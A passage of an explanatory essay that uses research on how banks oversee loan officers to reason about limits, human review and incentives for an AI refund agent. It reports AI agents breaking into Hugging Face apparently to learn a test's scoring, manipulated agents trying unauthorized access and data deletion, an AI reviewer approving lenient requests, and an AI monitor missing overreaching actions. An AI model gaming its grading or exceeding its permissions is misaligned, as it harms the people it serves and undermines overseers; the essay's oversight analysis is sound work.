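Reviewers who can't check a report may trust it less. Filomeni, Udell and Zazzaro (2016), in *Hardening Soft Information*, studied business loans at a large European bank. Loan officers at branches further from headquarters gave more favourable answers to the bank's standard questions about borrowers and were less likely to propose an override, which headquarters would have checked. Among firms with the same final score, those whose loan officer worked further from the approver received less credit.

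The number of management levels can have a similar effect. *Estimating the Effect of Hierarchies on Information Use* (Liberti and Mian, 2009) examines the effect of having more levels between the person who collects information and the person who approves the loan. According to Brown and colleagues' summary of this line of work, staff collect less soft information and use it less often when the distance is large.

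The Indian bank branches that gained a layer of management show how this can affect lending. Junior managers still approved small loans, but the new senior manager could overrule them. Skrastins and Vig found that, besides the fall in lending and the rise in delinquencies described earlier, the average small loan shrank by 5.4% and loan sizes became more alike. They take the uniformity as a sign that the branches knew less about their borrowers, because a well-informed bank lends more to strong borrowers and less to weak ones.

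This is almost the opposite of Berg's result, and the reviewers' incentives may partly explain why. The Indian bank judged its managers on how much they lent and how profitable the lending was, so the new senior manager had much the same goals as the junior ones. Berg's risk managers had a clear reason to look for problems that loan officers preferred to overlook.

The kind of information probably matters as well. A risk manager can check a mortgage applicant's income and a home's valuation from the documents. Small-business lending relies more on soft information, and Brown and colleagues suggest this is one reason review helped in Berg's study but not in theirs. Refunds are closer to mortgages in this respect.

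Review also takes time. At the Indian bank, a branch assessed an application in about 10 days if it could approve the loan itself, but an outside office took two months because the files travelled by post. The shop can send a file instantly, so its delay depends on how many claims are already waiting for staff.

#### Checking the facts independently

One remedy for biased reports is to have someone else look at the same facts. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008) studied a commercial bank that routinely reassigned borrowers to new loan officers. Officers tended not to report bad news that reflected poorly on their own ability. When they expected a successor to take over, their reports became more accurate and contained more bad news. Reporting a problem harmed an officer's career less than having a successor expose it. Successors' careers didn't suffer for bad news they reported in their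 first six months, so they had little reason to hide it.

Only part of this mechanism is likely to work with AI agents. A second reviewer who opens the order record can still find the first agent's mistakes. But the agent has no career to protect, so the prospect of being found out may not make its first report more honest.

### People who overrule automated advice

Some lenders ask people to review software's recommendations, which is closer to a member of staff reviewing an AI agent's decision. Software is often the better judge, so the case for letting people overrule it isn't obvious. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) found that a machine was better than people at underwriting car loans, which means assessing their risk and terms. According to *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the human underwriters had a reason to set prices too low to win business, and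 they were worse at processing hard information in complex cases.

But a person who does worse than the software when working alone may still improve on its advice. Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) tested this in a field experiment on trade credit, in which a supplier delivers goods now and the customer pays later. All the lenders received recommendations from an automated system, and the researchers gave half the lenders more freedom to depart from the recommendations. Chen and colleagues report that the lenders with more freedom reduced their credit risk more on average, especially for private clients without social media accounts. A likely reason is that the system had less information about those clients.

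Chen and colleagues studied a company in China that lends to small businesses. Its loan officers made all the decisions until 2020, and an AI model made them from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, the model has recommended whether to approve each loan and at what amount, interest rate and term, and a loan officer has made the final decision. The model uses more than 20,000 variables. The officer also meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who took the application.

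The study covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The AI model had recommended refusing 61% of them. On average, the officers also lent more than the model recommended, at a lower interest rate and for longer. The company earned about 13,150 yuan per loan, compared with an estimated 12,110 yuan if it had followed the model. But the officers' changes reduced the profit on about 43% of the loans.

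That average gain is weak evidence that the officers chose better. Nobody knows how the loans would have turned out on the model's terms, so Chen and colleagues had to assume that borrowers would have been just as likely to default on those terms. Under that assumption, lending more to the same borrower usually looks more profitable. The sample also contains very few loans on which the company failed to recover the money it lent. The comparison between kinds of cases is more useful because the same assumptions apply to all of them.

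The table below shows how much more or less profit the officers added in each kind of case than in other cases, in yuan per 100 yuan lent.

| Type of case | Difference in profit added |
|---|---|
| Notes mention support from the borrower's family | +0.46 |
| Notes explain a lawsuit or unusual cash flows | +0.44 |
| Officer wrote long notes | +0.37 |
| Notes discuss the prospects of the business | +0.22 |
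| Existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | +0.22 |
| Approval around a public holiday | −0.38 |
| Approval at the busiest hours of the day | −0.23 |
| Officer asked for information the AI model had already used | −0.48 |
| Application came through staff in a remote area | −0.60 |
| Officer had approved fewer loans than colleagues | −0.70 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same home town | −1.00 |
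| Borrower also had loans from other lenders | −1.47 |

The effects range from about 4% to 24% of a standard deviation, a measure of how much results vary between loans. None is large for a single loan. Officers helped most when they learned something that wasn't in the model's data, such as whether the borrower's children would contribute to repayments. They helped less, or did harm, when they had a reason to be lenient or reviewed information the model had already used.

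The largest negative effect is for borrowers with several lenders. Chen and colleagues attribute it to algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a computer's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. The model is good at complex cases, so officers should have deferred to it more. But the figure shows only that officers did worse on these loans, which may have other causes. When Chen and colleagues considered all the factors together, the effects of discussing business prospects and of asking for information again were no longer clearly different from zero.

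In July 2024 the company began to judge officers on defaults as well as on the number of loans they approved. Afterwards, notes about family support and business prospects were associated with larger gains, and home-town ties did less harm. But losses on complex cases also grew, and the effect of busy hours and holidays appeared only after the change. Officers with more reason to worry about defaults may have relied more on their own judgement, including when they were tired.

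For the refund agent, this suggests sending staff the cases where they can find out something new. Staff can phone the courier about a missing coffee machine or ask the customer for another photograph. They are less likely to add anything if they only reread the order record the agent has already checked.

### Approving an AI agent's actions

A reviewer with half an hour for each loan can ask questions, but people who supervise AI agents often have to answer a long series of short requests. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, asks the user's permission before it changes a file or runs a command. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users accept 93% of these requests and warned of approval fatigue, in which people who answer many requests stop paying close attention to them.

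The acceptance rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, because the value of review depends on which requests people refuse. The risk managers Berg studied approved about 80% of applications and still halved the default rate. Perhaps 93% of what Claude Code proposes is harmless.

Two users with the same acceptance rate can stop very different numbers of harmful requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 50 of them harmful, and the user accepts 930 (93%). A careful user might refuse 45 of the harmful requests and 25 harmless ones. A user who refuses 70 at random will stop only three or four of the harmful ones.

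The shop can find out which kind of reviewer it has by mixing invented claims in with the real referrals. If staff approve a $400 refund for an order the courier never collected, they aren't reading the record. Invented claims also give staff a reason to stay alert when nearly all the real ones are valid.

Approval fatigue means a lower limit isn't always safer. If the shop cut the refund agent's limit from $100 to $10, staff would have to review most of its 1,000 daily claims. They would spend less time on each one, and the few large or suspicious claims would be harder to notice among hundreds of routine ones. Chen and colleagues' finding about busy hours is consistent with this, although the effect was small and the officers they studied had far more time for each case.

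### Using a second AI system as the reviewer

An AI reviewer can check every action without getting tired, so it seems a natural remedy for approval fatigue. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model decides whether to block an action instead of asking the user. Anthropic shows this model the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the decision. In Anthropic's tests, the system blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. That may be better than a person who approves requests without reading them, but it would be a poor safeguard for irreversible actions.

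Anthropic's shop experiment, Project Vend, is closer to the refund example. The company let an AI agent called Claudius run a small shop in its office, setting prices, ordering stock and dealing with customers. Customers often persuaded it to give discounts. In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash supervised Claudius as chief executive.

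The supervision had mixed results. Claudius gave about 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items. But Seymour Cash approved Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so the shop lost some of the money it had saved on discounts.

Both agents ran on Anthropic's Claude models, and Anthropic suspected that many of the shop's problems came from training the models to be helpful. The chief executive had different instructions from the agent below it, but probably the same inclination to please the customer. Berg's risk managers, by contrast, had a reason to refuse. One experiment in an office shop can't show how AI reviewers perform in general, and other changes made in the same phase make it hard to say what the chief executive contributed.

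A shop that uses an AI reviewer should therefore test whether the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the refund agent. If the agent wrongly approves 10% of invalid claims and the reviewer independently misses 10% of those, 1% of invalid claims get through, compared with 10% if the reviewer approves all the same claims as the agent. Using a different model for the reviewer may help, but models from different companies can share a weakness if their developers trained them in similar ways.

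### A reviewer for the refund agent

Above all, a reviewer needs a reason to disagree. The shop shouldn't judge the staff who review refunds by how many customers they satisfy or how quickly they clear the queue, because both measures reward approval. Judging them only by the money they refuse to pay would be just as bad, since they could score well by refusing every claim. Berg's bank dealt with this by expecting its risk managers to accept a certain share of applications. The shop could instead audit a sample of decisions and count both wrongly paid and wrongly refused claims.

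Reviewers also need information that doesn't come through the agent, including at least direct access to the order, the delivery scan and the customer's messages. The shop could show them this evidence first and the agent's recommendation only after they have formed a view. That takes longer but makes them less likely to accept a persuasive summary. When a claim depends on a fact missing from the records, reviewers need permission to contact the courier or the customer.

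The third requirement is time, which limits how many cases the shop can refer. If a member of staff costs $30 an hour, a five-minute review costs $2.50. Reviewing $400 refunds pays for itself if it stops one invalid payment in every 160 claims, but reviewing $60 refunds would have to stop one in every 24. A half-hour review costs $15 and would have to stop one invalid $400 payment in about 27 claims. These figures leave out the cost of wrongly refusing valid claims, which makes reviewing small refunds look even less worthwhile.

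The shop can test whether review helps by running a simpler version of Berg's study. For a month, it could send a randomly chosen half of the claims between $80 and $120 to staff and let the agent decide the rest. Someone who doesn't know which claims went to staff would then check a sample from each half. If staff make as many mistakes as the agent, lowering the limit would cost more without reducing mistakes.

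## Incentives and responsibility of the decision-maker

The proposal's third premise is that the decision-maker has reasons to decide well and that someone answers for the result. A bank can set a sensible limit and still lose money if its loan officers have a reason to make bad loans below it. Banks give loan officers reasons to decide well through pay, promotion and the threat of dismissal, and the shop has to find a substitute for these.

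### Pay for volume

In 2005, one of the largest commercial banks in the United States began paying some of its small-business loan officers based on how much they lent. *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) compares these officers with colleagues who stayed on a fixed salary, using more than 30,000 loan applications.

The officers in the trial received 80% of their old salary plus a bonus that depended on a score. Half of the score came from the amount they lent, a quarter from the number of loans and a quarter from the speed of their decisions. An officer qualified for the bonus only if later reviews found fault with no more than 5% of the officer's approvals.

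The bank wanted its officers to find new customers. In the 2017 revision of their paper, Agarwal and Ben-David report that the scheme led to 31% more loans and a 15% larger average loan. Yet they detected no increase in the number of applications. The bank had approved only 43% of applications in 2004, so officers could lend more by refusing fewer people. The default rate rose by 24%, so with 31% more loans, there were roughly 60% more defaults.

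The new loans looked no worse than the old ones because the borrowers' credit scores, the officers' own risk ratings and the interest rates were all about the same. Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that officers approved applicants whose hard information was good and overlooked unfavourable soft information. Credit scores also stopped predicting which of these borrowers would default. The problem was worst for loans larger than the bank usually made, where past experience was a poor guide.

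Neither of the bank's safeguards, the 5% quality check and a credit committee at each branch, prevented this. The committee made the final decision and included the branch manager, whose pay and career depended on how well the branch's credit decisions turned out. Like Berg's risk managers, the branch manager therefore had a reason to refuse bad loans. But the manager may have relied on the officer's account of the interview with the borrower, and an officer who wanted the loan approved had little reason to mention doubts.

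The bank had two personnel computer systems left over from a merger, and it changed the pay of all the officers in one of them. The assignment wasn't random, but it was probably close enough, since the two groups' applications and loans had been similar in the previous year.

### Pay for loan quality

The obvious remedy is to reward good loans and penalise bad ones. Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2012) tested this with experienced loan officers in India in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*. The officers made more than 14,000 decisions on real applications from a large bank's records under different pay schemes.

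Each scheme set three payments: one for approving a loan that the borrower repaid, one for approving a loan that defaulted, and one for refusing. An officer who cares only about money approves a loan if

*p* × (payment if repaid) + (1 − *p*) × (payment if in default) > payment for refusing

where *p* is the chance of repayment. The amounts in this table are invented, but they show how much the scheme matters.

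| Scheme | Loan repaid | Loan in default | Loan refused | Officer approves if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for volume | $30 | $30 | $0 | 0% |
| Reward for good loans | $30 | $0 | $10 | 33% |
| Reward and penalty | $30 | −$270 | $0 | 90% |

If the bank earns $5 on every $100 that borrowers repay and loses $45 on every $100 in default, it should lend only when the chance of repayment is above 90%. Only the last scheme gives the officer the same threshold, because its penalty is nine times the reward.

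The experiment broadly supported this. Compared with a modest reward for good loans, pay for volume reduced the profit per loan by up to 5% of the median loan size. A scheme with larger rewards and a penalty for defaults raised it by up to 3.5%, and officers lent only slightly less. In half of the sessions, officers could read two of an application's nine sections free and had to pay three rupees for each of the others. Officers who faced a penalty took more care and paid to read more sections.

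Real banks can't easily copy such a scheme. A loan may take years to go bad, and officers respond less to money they will receive later. When Cole and colleagues delayed payment by three months, officers' effort fell by 5% to 14%. An officer also can't repay the bank for a large loss, a constraint economists call limited liability. To loosen it, the researchers gave some officers money in advance that they could lose through bad decisions. Those officers examined applications more closely and lent more cautiously, though profits changed only moderately.

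Pay also changed how officers rated risk, and perhaps what they believed about it. Officers with strong incentives to approve rated the same loans up to 0.3 standard deviations better, enough to move an average loan from the 50th to about the 62nd percentile. They were more generous about the borrower's character and even about the business's ability to cover its interest payments, which is mostly hard information.

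None of the officers' pay depended on these ratings. Cole and colleagues suggest that officers don't like to think they are approving bad loans, so they persuade themselves that the loans are good. A bank that tracks its officers' ratings could therefore believe its loans are getting safer when they are getting riskier.

#### A bonus that officers could lose

An international bank used a simpler penalty for years. In *Financial Incentives and Loan Officer Behavior*, Behr, Drexler and colleagues studied its 271 loan officers, who had full authority over their loans. Each month, an officer earned a bonus proportional to the amount lent in each of six categories, such as small business or farm loans. If more than 3% of the money in a category was at least 30 days overdue, the officer lost that category's bonus for the month. Bonuses could reach 150% of the fixed salary.

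Behr and colleagues compared each officer's behavior in the same month in a category close to the 3% threshold and in one well below it. Where the bonus was at risk, officers did more to get existing borrowers to pay and also made more and larger loans. Overall, the scheme increased lending without a significant change in loan performance, a much better result than the American bank's.

Another possible, less flattering explanation for the increase in lending is that new loans helped officers keep their bonuses. An officer with €1,000,000 in loans and €32,000 overdue has an overdue share of 3.2% and loses the bonus. The officer can get below the threshold by collecting a little over €2,000, or by lending another €70,000, which lowers the share to 2.99% even if no late borrower pays. The bank also moved loans to a specialist unit once they were 60 days overdue, so each bad loan counted against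 the officer for only about a month.

Officers reacted most in the second half of the month, as the bonus date approached. Behr and colleagues cite a similar pattern in Tzioumis and Gee (2013), where mortgage officers approved more marginal applications towards the end of the month. Loans from the last day had higher delinquency rates.

#### What supervisors advise

In a 2009 speech that Cole and colleagues quote, Daniel Tarullo, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, blamed part of the financial crisis on bonuses for making a lot of loans. The revenue behind the bonuses arrived at once, while the risks could take months or years to appear. In 2010, US banking supervisors issued guidance on incentive pay, suggesting that banks could adjust bonuses for risk, pay them later, measure results over a longer period or make pay less sensitive to short-term results.

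These remedies can also weaken useful incentives. In the Indian experiment, delaying payment of the bonuses reduced the harmful effect of volume bonuses, but also the useful effect of quality bonuses.

### Making individuals accountable

A bank can also give officers a reason to take care by making it clear who made each decision. The Chinese reforms of 2002 and 2003 did this and also delegated more lending. Qian, Strahan and Yang (2015) found that the bank's internal risk ratings predicted loan outcomes better after the reforms. In the American bank, paying for volume made credit scores worse predictors of loan outcomes.

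Greater authority may explain part of the improvement, but the study suggests that officers' judgements can improve without a new bonus. This matters for an AI agent because a bonus isn't available.

### Training reward in place of pay

An AI agent's training reward is the closest thing it has to a bonus. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many tasks, scores each attempt and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. If the score for handling a complaint is the customer's satisfaction rating, the reward is in effect a volume bonus, because paying an invalid $60 claim scores well and refusing it scores badly.

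Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, raised this problem at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading (*'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia, 2026). He was warning about AI systems taking control from people, a far greater danger than mistaken refunds, but a refund agent could be trained the same way.

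In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR investigated and found that the agents seemed to have done this mainly to learn how the test was scored.

In some ways, a developer is better placed than a bank. A training penalty takes no money from anyone, so limited liability does not cap its size. The developer can also train on old cases with known outcomes, which avoids the problem of late payment. Suppose a wrongly paid claim costs the shop $60, while a wrongly refused one costs it $180 in lost future orders. The shop should then pay whenever the chance that the claim is valid is above 25%, and a developer could set the training scores to match.

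That works only if the graders can tell valid claims from invalid ones. If they miss a doctored photograph, training rewards the model for accepting it as real.

A training reward also differs from a bonus because it has usually shaped the agent's behaviour before the shop starts using it, whereas a loan officer responds to a bonus that is still to come. If the bank drops a bad bonus, officers can change their behaviour the next month, but the refund agent will keep behaving the same way until someone retrains or replaces the model, though clearer instructions may help a little.

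A shop that uses an AI agent usually doesn't choose the reward the model was trained on, and may never learn what it was. A bank can safely assume that its officers want money, but nobody can be sure what a model has learned from its reward. A model trained on satisfaction ratings might have learned to please customers or to end conversations quickly.

Dismissal works less well as an incentive for an AI agent than for a loan officer. The shop can stop the losses by switching the agent off, but there is no good reason to expect that prospect to make the agent more careful beforehand. Replacing it with another copy of the same model would change nothing, since every copy has the same tendencies.

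In the Indian experiment, officers with a reason to approve loans also rated them as safer. An agent that tends to pay refunds may likewise overestimate the chance that a claim is valid, so the shop shouldn't use the agent's confidence to decide which refunds need review.

### The vendor and the shop

Even if the AI agent can't be given a reason to take care, the people who build and use it can. Many shops would buy a refund agent from a vendor, whose incentives would depend on the contract. Suppose the vendor charges $1 for each complaint the agent settles without help from staff, which works like a volume bonus. An invalid $60 refund then earns the vendor $1 and costs the shop $60.

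A penalty can correct this, as it can for a loan officer. If the vendor had to repay 10% of every invalid refund, it would lose $6 on an invalid $60 claim, so it would gain from settling a claim of that size only when the chance of the claim being invalid was below one in six. Unlike the agent, the vendor can act on the incentive by retraining the model or improving its checks.

The shop loses money when its agent pays refunds it shouldn't, but customers bear the immediate cost when the agent wrongly refuses them. The shop might therefore be content with an agent that is too strict. Customers need a way to appeal to a person, and the shop should count successful appeals as the agent's mistakes.

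Banks that buy AI systems often know little about the vendor's training data or model, yet they remain accountable for the results. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, described this difficulty in its June 2026 draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

The draft suggests that a bank in this position test the system more before using it, start with low-risk tasks, supervise it more closely and ask for warranties and indemnities (promises to cover certain losses). The FSB calls such measures sub-optimal and says the bank may decide not to use the system if none of them reduces the risk enough.

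Inside the shop, one named manager should be responsible for the refund agent's results and have the power to lower its limit. The FSB draft recommends that staff who did not design an AI system monitor it after launch, because they will be more objective. If the manager's pay depends on how much the shop saves on customer service staff, the manager will be rewarded for the savings before the agent's mistakes appear. Loan officers' bonuses had the same problem before the financial crisis.

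### Insurance and bonds

Personal liability provides compensation for mistakes and makes people careful to avoid them. Insurance can pay for an AI agent's mistakes, but a policy that covered every loss in full would weaken the shop's reasons to check the agent's work. An insurer can preserve some of those reasons by leaving the first part of any loss with the shop and by charging more to shops with poor controls.

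Banks insure themselves against dishonest employees, but a policy that requires proof of dishonesty may not cover software that misread a claim. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT that found a 978% rise in US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2021 and 2025. The article adds that standard policies leave significant gaps in coverage.

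A bond is closer to the sum that Cole and colleagues gave officers to lose. The vendor would deposit money, and the shop could draw on it when the agent paid an invalid claim. The bond must be large to be useful. If the agent pays out $36,000 a day and 2% of that goes to invalid claims, the shop loses $720 a day, and a $20,000 bond would last about four weeks.

AI agents also tend to fail together, which exposes an insurer or a vendor to larger losses than a single dishonest employee would. One faulty update could affect every shop that uses the model. If 1,000 shops each had a daily cap of $45,000, together they could lose up to $45 million a day. A vendor might not have the money to honour its promises to all of them, and an insurer would have to charge for the risk of simultaneous losses.

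Insurance and bonds can cover some of the losses that a loan officer could never have repaid, and they can give the vendor and the shop a reason to be careful. Neither changes how the agent decides, so the shop still needs a limit that caps the loss.

### Teams of AI agents and credit committees

Companies often divide work among several AI agents, which makes it harder to say which of them should have noticed a problem. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) investigated why teams of agents can act less safely than a single agent. On software and consulting tasks, much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams did less checking and were more likely to ignore problems or pass them on.

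Adding checkers may not help if each of them checks less. Suppose a single agent compares 90% of claims with the delivery scan. In a team of three, each agent might check only half of the claims because it expects the others to check too. If they choose claims independently, 87.5% of claims are checked by at least one agent, so the shop's coverage is slightly worse than with a single agent.

The OCC warns that credit committees have a similar weakness, and the American bank's branch committees didn't prevent the rise in defaults. A person on a committee may take less care because the others would share the blame. AI agents have no job or reputation to lose, so shared blame can't fully explain why they take less care. They may have picked up the habit from human writing, or each may have lacked a clear instruction to check.

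The remedies that worked in the study support the idea that instructions matter. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinating agent publish a safety specification. Group chats and peer criticism among the agents didn't reliably help. An agent can therefore benefit from a clearly assigned duty without fearing punishment.

Suppose a shop uses one agent to read messages, another to look up orders and a third to issue refunds. It should make one of them responsible for checking the delivery scan, so that the payment system can reject any refund without a record of that check. The agent is responsible only for doing the check, and a person still has to answer for the result.

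Certavixx Technologies, a technology vendor, argued in its reply to the FSB that a bank's specialists in areas such as cyber security, data and model risk each see only one component of an AI agent, and that nobody is accountable for the authority of the system as a whole. The vendor has a commercial interest in the subject, but its point is sound. The simplest answer is to make one person responsible for the agent's limit.

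### Where financial regulators stand

US banking regulators have so far said little about who should answer for an AI agent. In April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank relies on a faulty or misused statistical model. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance also excludes software that only follows fixed rules. If a bank used fixed rules to enforce an AI agent's limit, the guidance would therefore cover neither the agent nor the rules.

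The guidance isn't binding even on the models it does cover, and supervisors won't criticize a bank for departing from it. The agencies said they planned to ask for public comment "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including AI agents.

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, favours lighter regulation of low-risk uses of AI (Campbell, *Bowman*, July 2026). She also chairs the FSB committee responsible for its work on AI.

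The FSB has gone further than the US agencies. Its June draft recommended that one or two people approve an AI agent's transactions above a certain value. It also suggested recording what agents do and keeping them from using payment systems directly. Under the draft, firms should investigate when staff approve everything an agent recommends. The draft leaves ultimate accountability with firms and individuals, even where machines do most of the monitoring.

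The FSB published its final report on 15 October 2026. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists the report's 12 recommended practices, which are voluntary. The report describes tests at a large life insurance company, where people could manipulate AI agents into trying to access systems without permission. One agent tried to delete data files.

The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that the final version of the Financial Stability Board's (FSB) guidance now asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, much as a loan officer must refer loans above a set limit. But the FSB dropped its earlier advice to treat AI agents as "synthetic employees", and warned instead that they "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected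 ways.

The FSB has kept the part of bank practice that doesn't depend on the decision-maker having motives, and dropped the assumption that an agent will respond to management as an employee would. The evidence on pay supports that choice. Banks knew what their loan officers wanted, yet the officers' incentives still went wrong, and a shop knows much less about its refund agent.

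## What a track record can show

The proposal's fourth premise is that past results predict the AI agent's future behavior. Suppose a shop's staff have checked 300 refunds the agent paid and found no errors. The shop wants to know how often the agent might still make a mistake, and whether the record justifies a higher limit.

### How much a clean record proves

A clean record can rule out high failure rates, but it doesn't prove a failure rate of zero. An agent that fails once in 20 cases would almost certainly fail at least once in 300, while one that fails once in 1,000 has a 74% chance of getting through all 300 without a failure.

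To find out which, let *p* be the chance that the agent fails in any one case. Assume that the cases are independent, so that a failure in one makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely. The chance of no failures in *n* cases is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians treat a result as surprising if it had less than a 5% chance of happening. The highest failure rate that fits the clean record is therefore the one where

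(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder written for surgeons, credits the rule of three to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. It warns against assuming that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet.

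After 300 clean refunds, the 95% upper confidence bound on the agent's failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains, this means that if the true failure rate were higher than 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. It doesn't mean the rate is 95% likely to be below 1%, because that probability also depends on what the shop knew about the agent beforehand.

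A wrongly paid refund costs the shop no more than the limit. With a $100 limit and a failure rate of at most 1%, the expected loss is at most $1 per refund. To keep the same $1 bound with a higher limit, the shop needs a proportionally longer record. The last column assumes that staff check every case, which takes five minutes and costs $2.50 per case.

| Limit | Failure rate that keeps the expected loss at $1 | Clean cases needed | Cost of checking them |
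|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1% | 300 | $750 |
| $1,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 | $7,500 |
| $10,000 | 0.01% | 30,000 | $75,000 |

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same calculation to safety tests of AI models and finds that tests of the usual size can rule out common failures but not rare ones. A model that fails once in 1,000 cases would pass a 520-question test without a single failure 59% of the time.

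The agent also has to be good enough to produce such a record. If it fails once in 10,000 cases, it has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 without a failure. To have an even chance, it would have to fail no more than about once in 43,000 cases.

The $1 figure is an upper bound rather than a best estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using 95% bounds in later decisions can backfire. If the shop had initially considered every failure rate equally likely, its best estimate after 300 clean refunds would be about 0.33%, or 33 cents per refund. Another common starting assumption gives half that. A shop that took the $1 as the real cost might keep paying staff to review claims the agent could settle. Winkler and colleagues prefer that people state openly what they already know rather than use a cautious figure throughout.

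A loan officer builds a record much more slowly than the refund agent, which handles about 900 small claims a day. In the study by Chen and colleagues, officers approved about 770 loans each in 2024. A bank expects some borrowers to default, so it compares default rates instead of waiting for a clean record. If 3% of an officer's 770 loans go bad, the officer's long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 4%, so even a full year's record may not be enough to tell a good officer from a mediocre one.

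### Related cases count for less

Refund claims are often related. If a courier drops a pallet of lamps, 100 customers may send similar photographs, and the agent will make nearly the same decision 100 times. Getting all of them right proves less than getting 100 unrelated claims right.

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the average number of cases in a cluster, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same cluster, which is 0 if the outcomes are unrelated and 1 if the whole cluster succeeds or fails together. Suppose the agent has 3,000 clean cases in clusters of 100, with a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, so the 3,000 cases count as about 275 independent ones. The rule of three then gives a bound of 1.1% instead of 0.1%, and the expected loss with a $1,000 limit could be $11 per refund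 instead of $1.

Kaur points out that using the reduced number in the formula for independent cases is only an approximation. A beta-binomial model, which represents the clusters directly, gives a bound of about 0.44% in this example. That is lower than the approximation gives, but still more than four times the original figure.

The correlation can be much higher than 0.1. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of AI models on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Across 30 models, the correlation within these clusters of questions was between 0.87 and 0.91, so the whole test was worth only about 130 independent questions. Refund claims probably vary more than questions built from one rule. But with a correlation of 0.9, the shop's 3,000 cases would be worth only about 33 independent cases, barely more than the number of clusters.

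The shop therefore needs to record the product, courier and kind of claim involved in each case, and to decide what counts as one case. A customer who tries 20 arguments in the same conversation has tested the agent once, because each argument builds on the agent's last reply.

### Copies of one model

A bank's loan officers differ in training and experience, so one may be too trusting of restaurant owners when a colleague isn't. They still follow the same policy, and a recession can hurt all their borrowers at once. But copies of an AI agent have much more in common. They run the same model with the same instructions, so a doctored photograph that fools one will probably fool the others.

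Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how strongly errors are correlated between copies of the same model. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 fairly small models, which estimated quantities that are hard to look up. Across the questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906. By the design effect formula, 30 answers were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. Averaging 30 answers reduced the typical error by only 1.7%, compared with at least 74% if the errors had been independent and had no common direction.

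The copies didn't influence each other's first answers. After subtracting the model's average error on a question, the copies' remaining errors were unrelated. They erred together because the model tended to get certain questions wrong in a consistent direction. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let copies discuss their answers over three rounds, disagreement fell by 93%, but the shared error hardly changed. Agreement between copies is therefore poor evidence that a refund is correct.

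Using different models helps somewhat. Their errors had a correlation of 0.591, so one answer from each of 30 such models would be worth about 1.65 independent answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

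More copies can't solve the problem. As the number of answers grows, their combined value as evidence approaches the equivalent of 1/ρ independent answers, where ρ is the correlation between them. For a correlation of 0.906, that is only 1.1. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) derives a similar limit for agents that share a base model, where adding agents averages out their individual errors but not the errors they share.

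One advantage of sharing a model is that the shop can combine its copies' track records. In these experiments, every copy answered the same questions, but copies of the refund agent handle different claims. If ten identical copies each have 300 clean and unrelated cases, the shop can count them as one record of 3,000. A bank can't combine ten officers' records to set one officer's limit. But any weakness missing from the record affects all ten copies, and so adds to the shop's total exposure.

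### Outcomes that arrive late or never

A loan may take months or years to default, so a recent loan can look good simply because it is new. Rapid growth makes this problem worse by raising the share of loans that are new. If a bank doubles its lending every year and 6% of its loans default, always in the year after the bank makes them, each year's defaults will equal only 3% of that year's lending.

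| Year of loan | Loans made | Defaults by the end of year 3 | Eventual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 200 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 400 | 0 | 24 |
| Total | 700 | 18 (2.6%) | 42 (6%) |

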